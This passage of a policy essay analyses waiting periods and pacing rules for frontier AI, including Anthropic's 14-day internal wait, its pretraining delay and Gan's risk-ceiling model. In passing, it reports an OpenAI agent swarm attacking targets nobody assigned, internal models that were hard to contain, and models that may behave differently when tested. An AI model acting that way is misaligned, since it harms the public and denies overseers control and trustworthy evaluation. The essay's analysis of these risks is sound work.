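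| 30 days | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 60 days | 45% | 86% | Over 99% |
| 90 days | 59% | 95% | Over 99% |

The May draft's 90 days would have added little to the chance of finding easy problems but more than doubled the chance of finding the hard ones. Nobody has measured k for frontier models, and it surely varies by kind of danger. A test of hacking skill may take days, while checking a model for hidden goals may take much longer or be impossible with current methods.

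AI testers have a large advantage over drug companies because they can run many copies of a model at once. If a model does something disastrous in one of every 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A well-equipped laboratory might run that many short tasks in a day, while a drug trial with 30,000 patients would take years. Researchers could therefore learn more about an AI model than about a drug during a wait of a few weeks.

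However, this works only if the tests resemble real use. Unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Some harms also depend on how millions of people respond to a model, or on criminals who spend months looking for a way around its safeguards. For these problems k is close to zero before launch, so a longer wait does not help.

### How a model differs from a drug

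Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so a ten-month review is short by comparison. A frontier model may lead the field for only a few months. If a developer has a three-month lead and waits 30 days when its rivals do not, it loses a third of that lead.

Delaying an AI model harms users much less than delaying a drug harms patients. If every developer releases a new model every six months and must wait 30 days before each release, users still get each model for six months, but a month late. They therefore spend one month in six with a model one generation older than they would otherwise have. Most will hardly suffer, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease may have nothing to take in the meantime. The exceptions are people who need an ability the older model lacks, such as a software maintainer facing attackers who already have that ability.

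An AI model's short life also leaves less time to learn about it after launch. The safety problems that Downing and colleagues counted often emerged more than four years after a drug's approval. Few AI models stay in wide use that long, so regulators need either faster monitoring than they have for drugs or lessons from one model that apply to the next.

Regulators also disagree about what a test should measure. A cancer trial can count how many patients survive, but AI evaluators have no equivalent measure of whether a model is safe. The executive order's tests measure only hacking ability. The FRONTIER Act sets a broader standard, requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA weighs drugs in a similar way, but it has trial data to work from, and AI regulators don't. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster.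 It would pass if the chance of disaster were 1 percent and fail if it were 3 percent, but no existing test can reliably distinguish the two.

The people who benefit from an AI model are often not those it harms. A patient with pancreatic cancer may sensibly accept a risky drug, and Isakov and colleagues' looser thresholds for severe diseases depend on the same patients facing both the risk and the benefit. But if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital never agreed to that risk. This is an argument for reviewing models more strictly than drugs, at least for dangers to outsiders. But delay can also harm outsiders if it keeps a useful model from the people who protect them.

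Finally, developers keep changing their models after release, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. The FRONTIER Act requires a new risk assessment for some changes, such as letting customers retrain a model, publishing its weights or adding a feature. If each of these changes started a new 21-day wait, a developer might delay small safety improvements or combine them into one large update. If none did, the public could soon be using a model quite different from the one the evaluators tested.

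### Models at work before launch

A waiting period that applies only to an AI model's launch still lets the developer use the finished model internally and immediately to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. A drug company, by contrast, can do little with a new drug before approval except test it.

The executive order's 30-day period applies to releases to outside partners. Warner's 21-day period applies before a model enters interstate or foreign commerce, so it probably doesn't cover a model used only by the developer's own staff. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, but it would also require developers' published frameworks to explain how they decide whether to use each model internally. The June draft included a way to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

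Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

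OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases would address concerns about the public, but not about what the models do inside the company. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Outsiders can't check how serious the control problems were. But the July break-in at Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased OpenAI model, had already shown that a model can do harm outside the company before it is launched.

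Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause will last until the company's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improve. The pause protects people from criminals who would use the models, but it does little about a model that misbehaves on its own while Anthropic uses it internally.

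A long wait before public launch can add to the danger if internal work continues at full speed, because the developer keeps getting stronger models while outside researchers study older ones. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, reports that the evaluation organization METR found Anthropic's AI capabilities improving twice as fast in 2026 as in the previous year and a half. METR attributed almost all of the increase to the use of AI in research. At that pace, a 90-day wait before launch leaves the public as far behind the developer as a 180-day wait would have at the earlier pace.

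The companies have made some voluntary promises about internal safety. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But no law requires the companies to keep these promises.

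### Anthropic's 14 days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted a wait that applies to its own research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which build better ones in turn. He offered the company's wait as a first step. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can still use it, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. (Anthropic also postponed its next large training run.)

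Amodei wants a much longer wait in law:

| | Anthropic's own wait | Amodei's proposal for law |
|---|---|---|
| Who waits | Anthropic | All companies at or near the frontier |
| How long | 14 days; may grow | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it substantially |
| Which models | Each one that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| What must wait | Research to make future models more capable | Using the model to improve future frontier models |

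Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), gives two purposes for a waiting period. One is to prevent the tightest form of the loop in which AI models improve their successors, where a new model starts improving the next one immediately. The other is to give human researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to its successor.

A 14-day wait is better for slowing the loop of AI research than for studying the model. If a company produces a new model every six months, the wait takes up about 8 percent of the cycle. If AI research sped up until a new model appeared every month, it would take up almost half. The wait therefore restrains a company more as the loop gets faster, as a limit on speed should. For studying the model, 14 days is enough to find obvious problems but probably not subtle ones. With a k of 0.3, the chance of finding a problem is 13 percent,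 compared with 45 to 59 percent for the wait Amodei wants in law.

The wait slows research by less than its full length, because the company can go on using its previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, and the wait lasts W days, the time lost is

D = W × (1 − 1/s)

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
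|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The losses are largest when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when researchers most need time to study it. This simple version assumes the wait ends before the next model is ready.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a much more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The medians are:

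| Wait before a model can help with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He welcomes both waits, partly because they would give companies practice at slowing down, but wants a longer one.

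Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits come to 84 days at most, and to 42 days if each generation doubles the speed of research. That is very little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. Reece thinks that even 14 days would limit the recursive part of the process. They may both be right, since a rule can stop a loop from running without human review and still leave too little time for the review to succeed.

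Competition probably explains much of the gap between the 14 days and the 60 to 90. In a passage Constantin quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only one company waited 90 days, it could lose most of its lead, while a law would delay its American rivals equally. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also points to pressure from investors. These pressures make the short wait understandable, but they also make the company's choice of 14 days poor evidence that 14 days is enough.

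Both versions of the wait would need careful definitions. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but researchers might learn much from a partly trained version before then. A developer could also divide one large advance into several small ones, none of which is "significantly" more capable than the last. Some research, such as work on getting a model to follow instructions accurately, makes the model both safer and more capable.

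Amodei also wants the law to place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The evaluators could check which model the research teams used during the 14 days, which is much easier than judging whether the model is safe.

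## Slowing the pace of frontier AI development

Pacing means slowing the rate at which developers create more capable models, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to a model that already exists. Suppose a developer finishes a stronger model every six months. If it holds each one back for three months before launch, the public gets each model three months later, but the developer's internal models improve as fast as before. If it instead takes nine months to build each model, its internal models improve more slowly too. During the extra months, nobody can steal the next model, use it to speed up research or lose control of it, because it doesn't exist yet.

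The disadvantage is that nobody can study it either, so researchers have to learn what they can from weaker models, as OpenAI's partners did with the smaller versions of GPT-2.

### Why 2026 and not 2023

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its main request, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Their inside knowledge is a reason to take their worry seriously, but it doesn't show whether slowing down would work.

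Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models now (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

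Amodei thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking. Studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can investigate the causes and test remedies. He believes that an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

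In terms of the earlier formula for learning by waiting, Amodei is saying that k was close to zero in 2023 and is now high. Koh and Sanguanmoo also considered the 2023 pause premature. Amodei's argument is plausible, but a developer could use it to put off slowing down indefinitely, because if researchers learn more from stronger models, they will learn more still from next year's. Some preparation also didn't depend on capable models. During a pause in 2023, companies could have secured their computers and governments could have hired evaluators.

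OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs and had already paused some development. Altman expected this to have downsides but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). On November 30 he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He wants the limits to rise as confidence in safety grows, which resembles an adaptive speed limit.

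### Four ways to set a pace

The AI Futures Project published its proposals about a week after the employees' letter and calls them tentative. Its example numbers are starting points for discussion:

| Option | Example | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Temporary pause** | Companies spend 100% of their computing power on serving outside customers | Quick to set up and fairly easy to check | Only a stopgap; leaves no computing power for safety research |
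| **Minimum shares of computing power** | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Companies keep earning money and do more safety work | Gains most of its time early, when models are less dangerous |
| **Older models for AI research** | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help with AI research | Slows progress most when AI is speeding up research most | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
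| **Risk ceiling** | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Limits the danger itself, and rewards safer methods | Depends on assessors' judgment |

The project would start with the simplest option, then use only one of the two middle options as it moves toward the risk ceiling with regulators' growing experience. The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of computing power for making models more capable.

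A company could try to pass off capability research as safety research, and an auditor would struggle to tell them apart. To discourage this, the project proposes requiring companies to publish whatever they do with the safety share. A company that used the share for capability research would pay the full cost and help all its competitors. However, a company may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

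If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 42 percent. If the 1 percent limit stretches development to 30 months and the companies run the full risk it allows, the chance is about 60 percent. The project notes that American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours. It proposes such a high limit out of concern that development at full speed would be much more dangerous.

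The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting now would clearly help and others think it would make little difference, but all favor a moderate trial so that regulators and companies can learn how to pace development.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

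The best-documented trial so far is small. On November 30, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

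*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic made separate decisions to pause general releases and to temporarily limit internal use of one frontier model while strengthening its monitoring. Only the pretraining delay is pacing in the sense used here.

Constantin reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff who had worked on making models more capable had recently switched to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following, including several leaders of the capability teams. Constantin also reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues it found in its internal systems.

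These figures count the work done but don't measure how much it reduced risk. Many of the 18,000 issues may have been trivial, and a thief needs only one remaining serious flaw. A direct measure would compare how often hired attackers reach the model's weights before and after the repairs, or how often the model misbehaves in tests its trainers have never seen.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An outsider would need to know the original schedule and what the company's computers did during the delay, both of which embedded evaluators could check.

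The six-week delay, if real, is a considerable sacrifice. It is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator that sets a pace would like to promise two things: that the danger never exceeds some level, and that the delay never lasts long enough for a rival to take over. The economist Li Gan examines when it can keep both promises. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an AI lab divides a growing stock of computing power among its customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The danger at any time is

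λ = (h + qv) × exp(−S)

λ is the hazard, the monthly rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. h is the danger of merely operating the current model, v is the speed at which capability rises, and q is the extra danger from each unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each additional 0.69 of S halves the hazard, and what researchers learn now also protects later models.

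Gan's scenario starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The regulator lets each level of capability arrive at most 12 months late, so development may last up to 30 months. It also caps the monthly hazard at 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

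With no safety knowledge at all, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from operating, which means a catastrophe within 11 days on average. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard 5.8 times. Even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, this takes at least

T = ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / (0.236a)

months, where a is the productivity of safety research, set at 1 for Gan's central case. When a is 1, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2.

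| Productivity of safety research (a) | Least time needed for safety work | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 months | Yes |
| 0.69 | 25 months | Yes, just |
| 0.6 | 29 months | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |
| 0.25 | 69 months | No |

Below a productivity of 0.57, no policy allows both promises to be kept, because the safety work alone takes more than 30 months. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unclear whether any policy does, because the lab also needs computing power to develop the model.

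Above 0.69, one policy that works is to learn first and develop later. For 12 months the lab puts everything into safety research. It then follows its original 18-month path a year late. By that time it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original research with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This version leaves nothing for customers until month 30. Gan also works out cheaper versions:

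| Policy | Productivity it needs | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None, but it breaks the ceiling | 75% at a = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A year of safety work, then all spare capacity to safety | 0.69 | 8% at a = 0.69; 2% at a = 1 | 13% | 100% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then capacity shared with customers | 1 | 8% at a = 1 | 4.1% | 52% |

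The five-year losses look modest because the best services come at the end, when customers have the strongest models and the most computing power. The second policy would leave a company with no customer revenue for two and a half years, so it is more useful as a test of what is possible than as a plan. The third is easier to imagine, but a regulator could promise it only if the regulator were sure that safety research is at least as productive as in Gan's central case.

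### The judgments behind the 8 percent

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent, the three companies and the one-year grace period from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as a worked example and says it is highly uncertain about them. Gan also cites much lower forecasts of catastrophe: 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Using these figures would not change the productivity that the promises require, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling were fixed, a less dangerous technology would need fewer halvings.

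The productivity of safety research matters most, and nobody has measured it. Gan infers it from another of the project's guesses, that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. He treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that a month of ordinary safety work must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The model's conclusion that a year of safety work helps a great deal is therefore partly an assumption. Someone who thinks a year would achieve little would use a lower value of *a*, and may find that the two promises conflict.

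The model also assumes that lessons from early AI systems apply fully to later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value as capability rises, productivity must be higher than in Gan's central case for the policy of learning first to keep both promises.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can raise the chance of catastrophe, because the world spends more months with each dangerous model. Gan finds that, in this case, minimum shares of computing power that delay development by a year raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points. Making research rely on older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the added time comes late, when models are most dangerous.

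If regulators have guessed wrong, minimum shares still fix when capabilities arrive but leave the risk uncertain, while a ceiling fixes the risk but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. If productivity is half of Gan's central estimate, the ceiling delays capabilities by 25 months instead of 12, and if it is a quarter, by 52 months. A government that fears losing its lead would probably abandon the ceiling long before then.

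Gan's results also bear on Amodei's argument about timing. In the central case, a year's pause works best at the very start, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive as models improve, and half of the early knowledge fades, the best start is about nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent. So even if researchers do learn more from stronger models, waiting for them may bring little benefit, and there is a danger of waiting too long.

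Some of the reduction in risk doesn't require slowing capability research. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines moving computing power from customers to safety research while capability research continues at full speed. This cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. With the same limit on lost services, the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Slowing capability research helps more when society is willing to give up more services, which is necessary to cut the risk from 51 percent to 8.

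### People who cannot wait

Slowing AI would delay its benefits too. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. As with a drug under review, nobody could say in advance which patients would die because of a slower pace.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers how the timing of advanced AI affects people who are already alive. A rough calculation illustrates the tradeoff for them. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, and losing control of it would kill everyone. A year's delay then saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only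 a tenth of the deaths, the threshold is 0.075 points.

By this standard, the reductions in Gan's scenario would be many times larger than needed to justify a year's delay. But the threshold applies to each year, so a 20-year delay would have to lower the risk by 15 percentage points. If safety research achieved nothing, a one-year delay could lead to up to 60 million deaths without making AI any safer. The calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests would strengthen the case for avoiding extinction. It also overstates the harm from slowing development, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and only cures that need a stronger model would come late.

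Bostrom also gives reasons to care about how a pause is designed. Gan notes that in one of Bostrom's models a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one, and that Bostrom lists a "compute overhang" among the ways a pause can backfire. Companies might keep accumulating chips during the pause, then advance very quickly when development resumes.

### Rivals and leaders

The usual objection to slowing AI development in only one country is that rivals will catch up. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese companies learn a lot by training on the answers of American models and by using algorithms that Americans discovered, so slower American progress would slow them too. The United States could also speed up again if China got too close.

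The project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. If China can steal each new model soon after an American company trains it, the United States gains little by racing ahead. Slowing down while improving security might even lengthen the American lead.

These replies support a slowdown of months rather than many years. The estimate of a year is a guess by people who favor pacing, and the government can use that year only once. The plan to speed up again requires the government to know how close China is, which may be difficult if Chinese companies don't release their best models. An international agreement could provide much more time, perhaps decades, but it requires another government's consent and better ways to detect cheating. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might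 then build powerful AI first.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit the company. He grants that Amodei's concern is probably sincere, but notes that it did not stop Anthropic from preparing to go public.

Whether slowing development favors the leading company depends on the rule. If every company may spend 5 percent of its computing power on new capabilities, the company with the most computing power stays ahead. A nine-month lag also preserves the order, because the leader's old models are better than its rivals'. But a cap on capability lets rivals catch up, and a company that slows down alone, as Anthropic says it has, gives up part of its lead. If the leader stands to gain from a rule, the details should be examined, but the rule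 isn't wrong for that reason.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's wider strategy undermines its stated aim. Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices, but its presence there also pushes them to go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension and believes the company's record justifies the strategy.

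### Who should decide?

Karpf mainly objects to AI companies setting the pace themselves. He doubts that embedded evaluators will be independent. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what employees at the next desk earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators paid equally well by Anthropic's backers will be reluctant to criticize it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it, and that voluntary monitoring looks more like Enron's relationship with its auditor.

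Amodei's proposal to require evaluators by law addresses part of this. In his November essay, he also says that states should be free to go further and that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal standards center decide when a pause is warranted. OpenAI's blueprint for governing frontier AI likewise relies on a stronger federal evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both accept, at least on paper, that someone else should make the final decision. But they are also helping to write the rules, and Karpf objects that Amodei mostly wants the government to require what Anthropic already does.

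The AI Futures Project warns that, under government control, officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they dislike. A rule about shares of computing power is harder to abuse, because it applies to every company equally and anyone with access can check it. This is a good reason to begin with cruder rules like this one, even if a risk ceiling would be better under honest and competent officials.

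### What would a developer keep?

A planned interval between price reviews makes a utility more efficient because the company keeps part of what it saves. Supporters of slowing AI development hope that developers will use the extra time for safety work. By analogy, developers will do so willingly only if they keep some of the benefit.

AI companies already keep some of the benefit of their safety work. Stronger security protects a company's most valuable property, so Anthropic had good commercial reasons to fix 18,000 security issues. Research on the dangers of future models is different, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on research that prevents $20 billion of expected harm, of which only 3 percent would have fallen on the company. It would save itself $600 million, less than the research costs, so it would have no financial reason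 to do it. Liability for accidents would raise the company's share of the harm, but no company can pay damages that exceed its own worth.

A fixed pause doesn't change this calculation, because it ends on the same day however much work the company has done on safety. Requiring a minimum share of computing power for safety research does force the company to use some resources, but it rewards the company for the resources it uses rather than the safety it produces, much as a utility commission that reimburses all costs rewards spending. A company could meet a 25 percent minimum with easy, publishable projects.

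A risk ceiling comes closest to a price cap. Rearranging Gan's formula gives the fastest pace that a ceiling c allows:

v = (c × exp(S) − h) / q

Suppose c is 0.05, h is 0.2 and q is 1. Capability may then rise by 0.05 units a month if safety knowledge divides the danger by five, and by 0.3 if it divides the danger by ten. Doubling the protection therefore lets capability rise six times as fast, and speed is what a frontier developer wants most. Similarly, according to Johnson, Amodei would rather block new models until their safeguards are ready than limit computing power, because blocking gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

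The comparison with utilities also shows how a ceiling could fail. A water company's savings appear in its accounts, but nobody can measure the risk from an AI model so directly. If assessors' opinions determine how fast a developer may proceed, the developer will benefit from persuading them as well as from being safe. And if the regulator lowers the ceiling whenever companies prove they can meet it, a developer has reason to hide a safety discovery until it needs one, just as a utility may hold back a saving until after the next price review. A regulator could weaken this incentive by fixing the ceiling for a set period, but it would then be slower to react to new dangers.

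A ceiling may also discourage companies from sharing safety methods. The AI Futures Project expects companies to cooperate on safer methods because these would lower each company's assessed risk. However, a company that publishes such a method lets its rivals speed up too, and so loses its advantage. Utilities rarely have this problem, since a water company loses no customers when another city's supplier copies its repair methods. Regulators could pay a cash prize for published methods that other developers adopt, so companies could profit from safety discoveries without keeping them secret.
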